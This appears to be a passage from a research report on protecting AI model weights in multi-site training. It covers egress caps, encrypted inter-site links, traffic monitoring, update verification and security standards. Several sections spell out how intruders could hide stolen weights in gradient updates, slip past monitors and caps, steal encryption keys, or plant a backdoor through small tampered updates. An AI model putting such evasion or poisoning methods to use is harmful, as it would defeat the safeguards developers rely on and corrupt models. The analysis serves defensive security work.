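Encryption doesn't stop an intruder inside a site, so the egress cap still matters. The developer has to exempt synchronization traffic from the cap without exempting other outbound data. This requires a separate path for training traffic, which developers can already build. It would also help if a monitor could recognize the traffic and check what each message contains, but checking the contents is much harder.

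### A separate path

AI data centers already keep much of their synchronization traffic separate from outbound traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes "north-south" traffic, which passes between a data center and the outside world, from "east-west" traffic among the machines inside. Gradients and activations are east-west traffic, and in NVIDIA's standard clusters they travel over a compute network with its own switches. Training at two sites extends that network beyond the building, so the heaviest internal traffic crosses the boundary where the cap applies.

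A developer could lay out the connection like this:

1. Each server has one set of network cards for training and another for everything else. The training cards connect only to the training switches.
2. The training switches lead to dedicated fiber, which has only one other end, at the second site.
3. An inline encryptor at each end encrypts everything that enters the fiber and accepts traffic only from its partner.
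4. All other outbound data leaves over a different cable, through the device that enforces the cap.

The separation is more reliable if it is physical. Cankaya points out that the location of a wire is better evidence of where data goes than the addresses in packet headers. If both kinds of traffic share a switch, a wrong setting or an intruder who controls the switch could send ordinary data over the uncapped path. Storage needs particular care because it holds the checkpoints, and some data centers connect it through the same switches as management and customer traffic.

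The capped path can be much smaller than the synchronization path. Using DeepSeek's published figures, Cankaya estimates that a cluster of 256 GPUs serving customers produces 385,000 tokens per second, or 0.77 Gbps of outbound traffic. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gbps, one ten-thousandth of the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's plan.

That bandwidth is still enough to copy out the trillion-weight model in 27 seconds, but most of it is used for labels and identifiers, which the usual format wraps around every few letters of text. The estimate therefore allows 250 bytes per token. At 2 bytes per token, the same output would need about 5 Gbps, or 52 TB per day. This is far above the 1 TB assumed earlier because the estimate assumes every GPU is serving customers at full speed. It therefore makes sense to strip the labels and identifiers inside the boundary and add them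 back outside.

Restricting the link to known locations doesn't control what software runs at each end. *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that releases encryption keys only to machines whose hardware can prove that they are running approved software. Distributed workloads ran 6.1% slower with this system than without encryption, compared with a 62% slowdown for an older approach. The slowdown looks acceptable, although the tests used high-performance computing workloads rather than frontier training. An intruder who takes over the approved software after the check could still use the link.

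### Encryptors fast enough for the link

Network operators can encrypt the link at several levels. MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame (the unit of data on a local network) between two directly connected devices. IPsec works one level higher, so its packets can cross ordinary routers, but it adds tunnel overhead, according to IP Infusion's *MACsec*. Optical encryption takes place in the modem that turns the data into light. On a dedicated fiber with only amplifiers in between, MACsec or optical encryption should be enough.

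Commercial encryption equipment is already very fast. Broadcom's Jericho4 router chip has MACsec encryption on every port and can combine four connections into one 3.2 Tbps port over distances of more than 100 km, according to Computer Weekly. Marvell's *MACsec for Scale-Across Networking* describes moving the encryption from switch chips into plug-in optical modules, which are easier to replace. Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme 2 x 1.6T 8 x QSFP-DD/QSFP-DD800 Encryption Module* describes a module that reaches 12.8 Tbps per chassis.

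Devices with stricter approvals are slower. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption hardware and software, has four levels. Level 2 requires hardware to show signs of tampering, and Level 3 also requires it to resist tampering. NIST's *Certificate #4869* covers the CN series of encryptors at Level 3 until November 2029, and sec-certs' *CN Series Encryptors* lists their top speed as 100 Gbps. NIST's *Certificate #4913* (2024) covers an older Ciena modem that can encrypt up to 6.4 Tbps, but only at Level 2.

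There is a similar gap in speed between government-grade encryptors. The National Security Agency (NSA) has certified Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* for Top Secret data, and it handles 200 Gbps, counting both directions. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE-10G (KG-175X) Encryptor*, which can also encrypt at the same layer as IPsec, handles 10 Gbps in each direction.

The fastest of these encryptors is the TACLANE-ES400, at 400 Gbps each way. Two fit in one rack slot, according to General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*. When the NSA certified the 10 Gbps model in October 2023, the company said in *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* that the 100 and 400 Gbps models would follow soon.

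The table shows how many devices one end of a link would need. The 64 Tbps column is for the trillion-weight model with a quarter of a second per exchange, and the 6 Pbps column is for Epoch AI's plan.

| Device | Speed each way | Approval | Needed for 64 Tbps | Needed for 6 Pbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLANE-10G | 10 Gbps | Top Secret | 6,400 | 600,000 |
| CN series, fastest models | 100 Gbps | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | 640 | 60,000 |
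| KG-142 | 100 Gbps | Top Secret | 640 | 60,000 |
| TACLANE-ES400 | 400 Gbps | NSA certification expected as of 2023 | 160 | 15,000 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 5 Extreme | 6.4 Tbps | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | 10 | 938 |

A cautious developer might place two encryptors from different suppliers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. This would double the number of 400 Gbps devices at each end of the 6 Pbps link to 30,000. With two devices per slot, they would fill about 360 racks of 42 slots. Each site in Epoch AI's ring has two such links, so it would need 60,000 devices, or about 1.4 million across all 23 sites.

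In practice, far fewer devices could be enough. For example, spreading each exchange evenly over the 4.8-second step would require 600 devices at each end, or 1,200 in series.

With DiLoCo, sites synchronize rarely enough that one device can handle the traffic. If two sites synchronize the trillion-weight model every 42 minutes, a 400 Gbps device can send the 2 TB in 40 seconds, which lengthens the round by less than 2%. The four-region run that Douillard reported used links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which one 10 Gbps device could handle.

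Encryptors protect whatever enters them, including data that an intruder sends through them. Any device that inspects messages therefore has to be on the inner side, where the data is still readable. The CN series has a mode that removes patterns from the traffic, so an outsider can't tell when the sites synchronize. This mode would also hide those patterns from the developer's own monitor if the monitor were outside the encryptor.

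### Recognizing training by its traffic

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) contains the most direct test of whether a monitor can tell training from other work. The researchers were studying verification rather than theft. They wanted to know whether limiting traffic between servers could show that a company was serving customers and not training a new model, for example under an international agreement.

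The researchers used two servers with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, joined by a 100 Gbps Ethernet link. For standard training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, both with fully sharded data parallelism across the two servers. For comparison, they used other models to generate text, images and short videos. Monitoring software on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds, and the graphs show averages over longer periods.

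| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2–3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, during an exchange | 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, between exchanges | None |
| Generating text | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |

Standard training thus produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as generating text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough calculation gives a similar ratio for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion weights. Training it at 10 seconds per step would generate about 260 GB of traffic per second in both directions combined. A group of 72 GPUs answering questions with it would send about 1.4 MB per second.

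In the DiLoCo test, each server trained Llama 3.1 8B alone for 500 steps before synchronizing. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still stood out clearly. The link could carry up to 12.5 GB per second, so the bursts were probably shorter and had higher peaks than the averages show.

Based on this evidence, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second between servers, either as an alarm or as a hard cap. They also propose a second alarm if more than 2 GB passes between servers in an hour. Under the hard cap, the 100 GB that DiLoCo sent would take 28 hours, and the 10 TB from standard training would take almost four months.

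The threshold suits the paper's small test cluster but may not suit a real one. The paper's estimate for 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 is above the threshold. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeds it, so even a company that follows the rules would need an exception.

They are frank about the other weaknesses:

- The monitor runs on the company's own servers, which makes its reports "trivially spoofable".
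- It watches only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A complete version would have to cover every network card and the management network.
- It can miss a short burst between two readings. A hard cap doesn't have this problem.
- They tried only basic DiLoCo. Future methods might need less traffic, and some existing kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning or adjusting a small fraction of the weights, already differ from the pattern they tested.
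- Real customer workloads at a large developer might send more data between servers than their tests did.

The result is convincing for ordinary training and text generation, where the gap is so large that the exact threshold hardly matters. It is weaker evidence about methods designed to spread their traffic evenly, such as Streaming DiLoCo. Observers outside the data center have an even harder task because they have to judge encrypted traffic by its volume and routing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that this difficulty seems to favor people who want to hide a training run.

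Traffic recognition helps protect weights mainly on the capped path, where a large transfer would look nothing like customer traffic. On the training link, large transfers are normal. A defender can predict how much data each step should send and look for any excess, but 2 TB of stolen weights spread over a day would add only 0.006% to the 35,000 TB that the trillion-weight run sends. Resending lost packets would add more, about 7 TB if the network lost 0.02% of them, as in one of Meta's simulations. The monitor would therefore need to count complete messages at the receiving end as well as raw traffic.

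### Checking what an update contains

Even a perfect count of the traffic can't show that a message contains only an update. A gradient is as large as the weights, so a message carrying weights instead could have the expected size and arrive at the expected time. Fully sharded data parallelism sends weights across the link by design, so finding them there wouldn't be suspicious.

The receiving site can decrypt the messages and run a basic check, rejecting any that don't have the expected number of values in the expected format. Packet headers and timing can also carry information, but a device at the boundary can rewrite the headers and send the packets on at regular intervals. For ordinary north-south traffic, Cankaya roughly estimates that such measures could limit hidden communication to about 100 bits per second. At that rate, copying the trillion-weight model would take about 5,000 years.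 The estimate needs testing on real traffic. Delaying packets is also more of a problem for training than for answering customers.

#### Statistical tests

The numbers in the message are a much larger concern than the headers. The receiving site can compare their overall size and distribution with earlier updates, or test whether applying them reduces the model's error. Covenant-72B used the second test to exclude poor contributions. These tests would catch a message full of unrelated data, which would disrupt training, but they are weak against small changes because an update can contain some other data and still improve the model.

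Comparing updates from different sites doesn't help much either. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, the outer gradients of different learners were nearly perpendicular, so a legitimate update may look very different from the others.

#### Recomputing a sample

A stronger check is to repeat the calculation. To verify a gradient from site A, site B needs the weights at that step, the settings and the text that A used. With data parallelism, B already has the weights and settings, and the text is tiny compared with the gradient. B then repeats A's forward and backward passes and compares the results. Checking only a few weights doesn't save much computation, because the gradient for each one can depend on every token in A's share of the batch.

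Checking everything would therefore take as much computing as A's share of the training, which defeats the purpose of having a second site. Checking 1% of the messages costs about 1% of that. If B picks a fraction p of the messages at random, its chance of picking at least one of k altered messages is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 altered messages and 99% for 500. A single altered message would probably escape.

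Site A must not be able to change its records after learning which messages B has picked. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends sampling from records that the sender has committed to in advance. The sender can commit to them with hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of the data changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies the idea to all data entering and leaving a cluster.

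The hardware for this is fairly cheap. Cankaya estimates that fingerprinting 60 Tbps of traffic at the edge of a data center would require $885,000 of equipment, about 0.01% of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1. If the cost rises in proportion to the traffic, a 6 Pbps flow would require about $90 million of equipment. That is more than a fifth of what Epoch AI budgets for its entire network, but small compared with the cost of the data centers.

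Storage is a bigger obstacle because the original data has to be kept until the check. Cankaya considers it infeasible to store all of a data center's internal traffic and suggests keeping random samples. For the trillion-weight run, a 1% sample would still be 350 TB per day from each site.

#### Why an exact match is difficult

The two sites may get different results even if both are honest. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and rounding then changes the last digits. A single different bit changes the hash completely, so a nearly perfect recomputation fails. Cankaya suggests storing the sampled numbers themselves so that they can be compared approximately. Recording enough about the software and running conditions to reproduce every bit might also work, but he calls this more speculative.

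Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon accurate recomputation will be practical. Cankaya expects network taps to be workable with current technology, though he lists reproducibility among the open questions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that highly accurate recomputation is not obviously feasible at short notice. Much of this work concerns rival governments that don't trust each other. A developer that owns both sites has an easier task because it can use the same chips and software at each and share all the data between them.

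Each check takes longer with DiLoCo because B has to repeat all 500 of A's local steps to verify one outer gradient, which takes 42 minutes on equivalent hardware. Checking 1% of the rounds still takes only 1% as much computing as A used, but small rounding differences can grow over the 500 steps.

A check that accepts approximate results leaves part of each message unverified. An update with a trillion values has a lot of room for other data, and even a tiny unverified share adds up over 17,000 exchanges per day. Inspection can make misuse of the link slower and riskier, but no check described here can guarantee that a message contains only an update.

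### The far end of the link

Data that an intruder sends across the dedicated fiber arrives at a second site that is also inside the developer's boundary. To steal the data, the intruder must still get it out of that site, past the cap on the site's ordinary outbound path. With data parallelism, the second site already has a full copy of the weights, so sending another copy there helps the intruder only if it is easier to get data out of that site.

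Both ends of the synchronization link have to be weight enclaves, isolated parts of the network where the systems with direct access to the weights run. Existing equipment can keep training traffic on its own path, but a link exempted from ordinary outbound controls is only as safe as the two enclaves it joins. If an intruder controls both, the receiving site's checks provide no protection. At least one proposed security standard would prohibit direct network links between enclaves.

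Inspection matters more with pipeline parallelism, because each site holds different layers and doesn't need the other's weights. An intruder at one site could use an unchecked link to collect the missing layers from an accomplice or compromised machine at the other. A message containing weights would at least be abnormal traffic between the sites.

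## How much does a second site weaken a single-enclave boundary?

The draft standard that would prohibit network links between enclaves comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at this level could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

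### The one-facility rule

Thiergart and colleagues propose three rules for weight enclaves that bear on multi-site training:

- Each enclave must be inside a single physical facility.
- A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network.
- Hardware must limit how fast data can leave an enclave. Staff have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media.

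The enclaves belong to a wider SL5 network, which may span distant data centers and offices but has no connection to outside networks. Traffic between its facilities must pass through at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. A researcher in a San Francisco office could therefore send a request to an enclave in a distant data center and receive the answer, as long as the answer fits within the limit.

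Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where it isn't. Gradients sent to a second site don't meet this assumption because they are as large as the weights.

The draft acknowledges that the rule may preclude geographically distributed training. It leaves open whether a long-distance link can be secured against a nation-state, even with several encryptors in series, and invites evidence either way. The ban is therefore a precaution, and the draft doesn't show that encrypted links are unsafe. The draft is version 0.1 and doesn't yet give a figure for the bandwidth limit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier AI developers fall short of SL5, so the draft describes a goal that companies have yet to reach.

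### RAND's advice on copies

RAND based its five levels on interviews with security and AI experts. The table shows the attackers each level should stop and the main measures that restrict where weights can go. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Restrictions on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Sensitive data stays inside the organization |
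| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the developer monitors every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices, with software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on the output rate |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for models in production use |

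From SL2 upwards, RAND advises developers to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. This is less strict than the one-facility rule, because those systems could be in two buildings. But every extra copy needs equally good protection. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes finding a less secure copy that the security team has neglected or forgotten. Attackers did this to Uber, taking user data from backups kept outside the company's main systems.

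With data parallelism, a second site always has another full copy of the model and may save checkpoints too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a checkpoint used to recover from failures is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. A developer could reduce this problem by saving checkpoints at only one site.

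Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered output limits an extremely useful defence that needn't interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. Exempting a training link from the limits therefore sacrifices little security in the doubters' view, but a great deal in the view of those who see the limits as the one defence that still works after a break-in.

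### What a second site adds

A second site has its own fence, guards, technicians and suppliers, and its own path for ordinary outbound data. Joint training also requires encryptors and optical equipment, keys that work at both ends, and a link between the sites that is exempt from the cap on outbound data.

A second site requires considerably more staff. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest internal clearance to be present at all times in the areas that hold protected systems. Covering 168 hours a week with two people takes at least 8.4 full-time employees per site, before allowing for holidays or sick leave. Four sites would need about 34. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens. A guard or technician may not be authorized to read the weights, but physical access can help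 someone get around that restriction.

Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in any year, independent of the others. With N sites, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

| Sites | At least one compromised | All compromised | Chance per site that would keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
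| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 1.3% |
| 23 | 69% | Practically zero | 0.2% |

With data parallelism, a thief can steal the whole model from any one site, so the chance that at least one site is compromised matters most. With pipeline parallelism, a thief who relies only on what each site stores has to compromise all of them.

The risks to each site are unlikely to be independent. If all four sites run the same software, a single flaw may expose them together. RAND gives the example of SolarWinds, in which hackers used one software supplier to get into large technology companies and many US government departments. Suppose a shared flaw has a 3% chance of exposing every site, and each site has a separate 2.1% chance of being breached on its own. Each site's total risk is still about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the four is breached is 11%, instead of 18.5% if the risks were independent.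 The chance that all four are breached rises from almost nothing to at least 3%, so dividing the model among them protects it much less.

If the risk at each site is 5%, the chance that at least one of four is compromised can't exceed 20%, no matter how the risks are related, so 18.5% is close to the worst case. But adding sites can raise the risk at each site above 5%. A security team that has to cover more places may do a worse job at each, and a developer may choose a site for its power supply even though it is harder to protect.

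Attackers can also choose which site to attack. If three sites have a 2% risk and the fourth has 14%, the average is still 5%, but an attacker who can make only one attempt would probably pick the fourth. Raising that site to the standard of the other three would then help far more than improving any of the others.

After a break-in, the cap still slows the theft of weights over the ordinary outbound path, but the sites' separate allowances add up. If each of two sites may send out 1 TB per day, a thief who controls both can send half of the trillion-weight model from each and finish in one day instead of two. Developers can prevent this by dividing a single allowance among all their sites.

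### Four ways in

#### A tapped link

Someone who taps the fiber between two sites is already outside the boundary, so the egress cap offers no protection. With fully sharded training, the traffic from a single step contains the whole model, so an attacker could record one step near the end of the run and store it in the hope of decrypting it later.

Encryption, preferably in two layers, is the main defence. Encryptors that authenticate their traffic also stop an attacker from altering messages unnoticed, but the attacker could still interrupt training by cutting the fiber.

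Thiergart and colleagues would also require hardened conduit and alarms around the cable wherever enclave traffic leaves a protected area, even for encrypted traffic between buildings. US rules for facilities that handle secret intelligence normally require this only for unencrypted traffic. Such protection is meant for nearby connections and would be very hard to provide along 1,000 km of fiber with amplifier stations, which is a good reason to treat a neighboring building differently from a site in another region.

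#### Stolen keys

An egress cap can't stop an encryption key from leaking, because a key is typically only 256 bits long. Even if a developer could limit hidden communication to Cankaya's estimate of 100 bits per second, an attacker could send out the keys for two encryptors in about five seconds.

Similarly, RAND notes that side channels, which are unintended signals such as radio emissions or changes in power use, can leak a key that unlocks the weights, though many experts consider them too slow to leak the full set of weights.

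At a single site, a thief with a key still has to get the encrypted weights past the cap on outbound data. When training spans two sites, the link between them already carries the encrypted weights outside, so a thief who has the keys and a tap on the fiber doesn't need to move any more data out of either site.

Developers can keep keys in tamper-resistant hardware and have different staff manage the two encryptors. They can also change keys often and delete the old ones, which protects traffic recorded earlier in the run but does little against someone who can steal the current keys. Even if the keys changed every five seconds, each pair would still encrypt the traffic from a full training step, which is all a thief needs with fully sharded training. With hybrid sharding, that traffic would contain only a gradient, so the thief would also need a recent checkpoint.

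#### A compromised endpoint

Encrypting the link doesn't help against an intruder who controls a training machine at the second site. The cap on the site's ordinary outbound path still applies, and checks that allow only approved software to run still work unless the intruder is exploiting a flaw in that software.

AI chips could add another layer of protection. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt data internally and deny the surrounding server access, so that taking over the server wouldn't expose the weights. Current chips don't fully do this. Memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs generally don't protect against physical attacks.

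The intruder may also try to reach the first site, either over the training link or, perhaps more easily, through the systems that manage the machines. These systems install firmware, schedule jobs and control the network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across an entire cluster. If one management system runs both sites, the intruder might not need the training link. Separate management systems would contain the damage better but require more staff and make a joint training run harder to operate.

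Responding to a suspected attack also becomes more disruptive. Disconnecting a suspicious site stops a run that synchronizes at every step, so the chips at the healthy site sit idle too. Developers may therefore hesitate to disconnect the link on weak evidence, which is often all they have early in an attack.

#### An insider at the weaker site

A technician at the second site may be able to remove a storage drive and carry it out. A single large drive could hold a full copy of the trillion-weight model, and neither encrypting the link nor capping outbound data would prevent the theft. Encrypted storage, searches at the exits and the two-person rule still help, provided that the insider can't also obtain the storage keys.

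Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. This makes it harder for one person to steal a model, but two colluding employees could defeat it, and a small site may have few people to rotate through these duties.

An insider at a site that runs the training software could take the developer's methods as well as the weights. A later RAND report on protecting such methods notes that they can leak through conversations or visible screens, so an egress cap does little to protect them. Sending the second site only compiled programs, without source code, would reduce the exposure but make faults there harder to fix.

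### Tampering with updates

An attacker who compromises a site can also damage the model without stealing it. RAND left this problem out of its 2024 report, but Nevo later proposed, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a national program to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the security field still lacks common terms for incidents such as a poisoned training run.

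Averaging gives each site considerable power over the combined gradient. Suppose site A's gradient for one weight is 0.4 and an intruder at site B wants the average to be −0.1. The intruder only has to send −0.6. In the two-stage all-reduce, B receives A's gradients for the weights B is responsible for averaging before it returns the results, so the intruder can return any values without planning ahead. With only two sites, A can't tell a false average from a correct one unless it recalculates B's gradient.

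In DiLoCo, momentum makes a harmful outer gradient from one site keep shifting the shared weights in later rounds. With two sites and the settings Douillard and colleagues used in 2023, the total shift eventually reaches 3.5 times the size of that gradient, unless later training corrects the error.

#### Limits on size

A developer can reject unusually large updates or scale them down. This prevents a single message from wrecking the model, but it doesn't stop a long series of small changes. Suppose an intruder shifts every averaged update by 1% of its normal size, always in the same direction. After 10,000 steps, or about 14 hours at 5 seconds per step, the shifts add up to 100 times the size of a normal update. Taking 10,000 full-size updates in random directions would move the model about as far.

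Ordinary training would partly undo any shift that noticeably increased the model's error. The intruder would therefore do better with a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger almost never occurs in normal text, training would do little to remove the backdoor, because it would rarely increase the error.

#### Comparing sites

Another defence is to replace the average with the median, the middle value. If three sites send 0.4, 0.2 and −100 for the same weight, the average is −33.1 but the median is 0.2. One dishonest site out of three cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest values. With only two sites, however, the median equals the average, so this method gives no protection.

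The median works less well when honest sites disagree, as they do when their outer gradients are nearly perpendicular. A wide range of values then looks normal, and a dishonest site can choose a harmful one from it. A standard ring all-reduce also can't compute a median, because the sites pass along running totals rather than their separate values.

More sites strengthen this defence but also give a thief more places to find the weights. A developer worried mainly about sabotage might therefore prefer five sites to two, while one worried mainly about theft would prefer two.

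#### Testing the result

Testing whether an update reduces the model's error, as Covenant-72B's validator did, should catch crude sabotage but could easily miss a backdoor. Recomputing a small sample of updates would probably miss a single altered message.

If a developer finds tampering, the safest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain from there. This requires knowing when the tampering began and having a clean checkpoint from before then. An intruder who can alter stored checkpoints as well as updates can defeat this recovery, so the site that stores the checkpoints needs especially strong controls.

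A second site adds another way to alter the model, but attackers can also sabotage a single-site run, for example by poisoning its training text. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate all outside data until it passes screening, though they acknowledge that existing detection methods can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers.

### The case for accepting a second site

Governments already connect classified networks across several locations. The US National Security Agency (NSA) includes in its requirements for such networks a design in which two sites use services hosted at a third, main site. An article published by AFCEA, a defence communications association, discusses fast encryptors for classified traffic between data centers. Government users and their contractors can get NSA-certified encryptors, which Thiergart and colleagues consider stronger than their own minimum requirement.

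These examples show that operating a secure network across sites is practical, but they don't show that such a network can withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches. One of its experts said that classified networks meant to have no internet connection made unintended contact with the internet about 300 times a year.

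For a model in public use, one more training site may make little difference, because the developer may already have copied the model to many data centers to serve customers. With the illustrative 5% annual risk per site, the chance that at least one of 20 serving sites is compromised in a year is 64%, and a twenty-first site raises it to 66%. For an unreleased model held at one site, a second site nearly doubles the risk, from 5% to 9.8%. Companies have also shared unreleased models with close partners. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of such models outside the company and its partner Microsoft.

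Serving sites legitimately send out much less data than training sites, so a cap on their output can be useful. They can also be much more isolated. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes serving sites that combine strict internal partitions with one-way data diodes, and argues that developers could build them with proven technology. The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Two training sites couldn't use this one-way design if they had to exchange gradients throughout a run.

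The argument from public models is also weakest for the models that need the most protection. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model may be more valuable for internal work than as a product. The company might never send such a model to many serving sites.

Thiergart and colleagues apply their rule to a "single physical facility" but leave open whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building. If the rule confined training to one building, a run could use only the power available there, which is tens of megawatts at a typical Meta data center. If a guarded campus counts as one facility, a developer can connect its buildings with short cables in alarmed conduit and use the same security staff throughout. The buildings would still need well-protected keys and separate controls on their machines, but they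 would avoid the long stretch of unguarded fiber that makes a distant second site much harder to secure.

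## Do low-communication methods help or hurt weight security?

A developer who needs a distant second site can still choose how much data the sites exchange. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo cut this traffic by a factor of hundreds or thousands, which should help a defence based on limiting outbound data. But the remaining traffic may still be large because it starts from a very high level, and cheaper links may lead developers to use more sites.

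### Model copies per day

If two sites take a training step every 5 seconds and synchronize at every step, each sends the other 17,280 copies of the model per day. The table counts a copy as the full set of weights at 16 bits each. The last column shows how long a thief would need to send one copy if the developer capped the link at its average training traffic and the thief took over the whole link.

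| Synchronization | Bits per weight | Copies sent by each site per day | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 17,280 | 5 seconds |
| Every 100 steps | 16 | 173 | 8 minutes |
| Every 100 steps | 4 | 43 | 33 minutes |
| Every 500 steps | 16 | 35 | 42 minutes |
| Every 500 steps | 4 | 8.6 | 2.8 hours |
| Every 30 steps, SparseLoCo | 0.22 | 7.9 | 3 hours |

These numbers are the same for a model of any size, because the updates grow in proportion to the model. If each step took 10 seconds, the daily counts would halve. In a large ring of sites, each site would send almost twice as much.

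Now suppose the developer wants a theft to take at least 100 days, even if the thief uses the whole allowance. The cap is then 0.01 copies per day. For the trillion-weight model, that is 20 GB per day, or about 1.9 megabits per second (Mbps). The time between exchanges is

days between exchanges = days a theft must take × (bits per weight sent ÷ bits per weight a thief needs)

This formula is for two sites and assumes that training uses the entire allowance.

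| Update | Cap lets out one 16-bit copy in 100 days | Cap lets out one 4-bit copy in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight | 100 days | 400 days |
| 4 bits per weight | 25 days | 100 days |
| SparseLoCo, 0.22 bits per weight | 1.4 days | 5.5 days |

The right-hand column applies if a thief would accept a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits each. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights may compress well below 4 bits, so the cap might have to be even tighter.

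At 5 seconds per step, 25 days is 432,000 local steps, while the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 2,000. Even with SparseLoCo, a run would need about 24,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 30 in the Covenant-72B run. Relaxing the target to 10 days cuts every interval in the table to a tenth, but a 4-bit exchange would still be possible only every 2.5 days.

In a later comment on his Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that upload limits looked somewhat less compelling because developers were moving towards smaller models. Smaller models are a problem for upload limits at a site serving customers, because the amount of text it sends out doesn't shrink with the model, but they don't change the intervals in the table.

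None of the tested methods would work under a cap strict enough to protect the weights by itself. Thiergart and colleagues would set the cap according to the model's size and the expected attackers, and the sites would then have to move larger updates on physical media.

### What a slower link makes easier

Low-communication training still needs an exemption from a strict cap, but the exemption can be much smaller. Exchanging 4-bit updates every 500 steps uses an average of 1.6 Gbps for the trillion-weight model. A single 10 Gbps encryptor approved for Top Secret data can handle that, so putting two in series at each end of the link requires four devices. Step-by-step training would require 1,280 for the same arrangement at its average rate. If the sites exchange the model in 24 fragments, each takes about 17 seconds to send, well within the 10-step delay that Streaming DiLoCo tolerated.

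Low-communication methods also make it practical for the developer to keep a complete log. Each site would send about 17 TB per day, or 1,700 TB over a 100-day run, whereas even a 1% sample of the traffic from synchronizing at every step would be 350 TB per day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a gateway device that captures traffic for later verification and removes opportunities to hide data in outgoing messages. For servers that answer customers, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which a message may leave only if it matches an incoming request. A similar rule for a training link could allow only one fixed-size update per round.

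#### Data hidden in updates

Lower traffic helps most against an intruder who hides stolen weights inside legitimate updates. Suppose the developer's checks leave 1% of each message unverified. With step-by-step training, an intruder could send a full 16-bit copy of the weights in 100 messages, or about 8 minutes. With 4-bit updates every 500 steps, the same theft would take 400 messages, or almost 12 days.

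To make the theft take 100 days, the checks would have to limit hidden data to about one part in 1.7 million of the step-by-step traffic, or one part in 860 of the low-communication traffic. Even the looser limit would be hard to enforce, because rounding differences can make an unaltered update look altered.

Exact replay would remove that excuse. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes an "event tape" that records which learners took part in each exchange, when updates arrived and when hardware failed. The system can follow the tape to repeat a run with bit-for-bit identical results. Google built this for debugging and studying failures. A security team would also need protected copies of the tape and the training data, since an intruder could otherwise falsify both.

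If the developer exactly replayed 1% of the messages, it would have a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 400 altered ones. An intruder who replaced whole updates would need to alter only four messages, and the chance of detection would drop to 4%. But four updates full of unrelated data would probably disrupt training, so simpler tests should catch them.

#### Disconnecting a suspicious site

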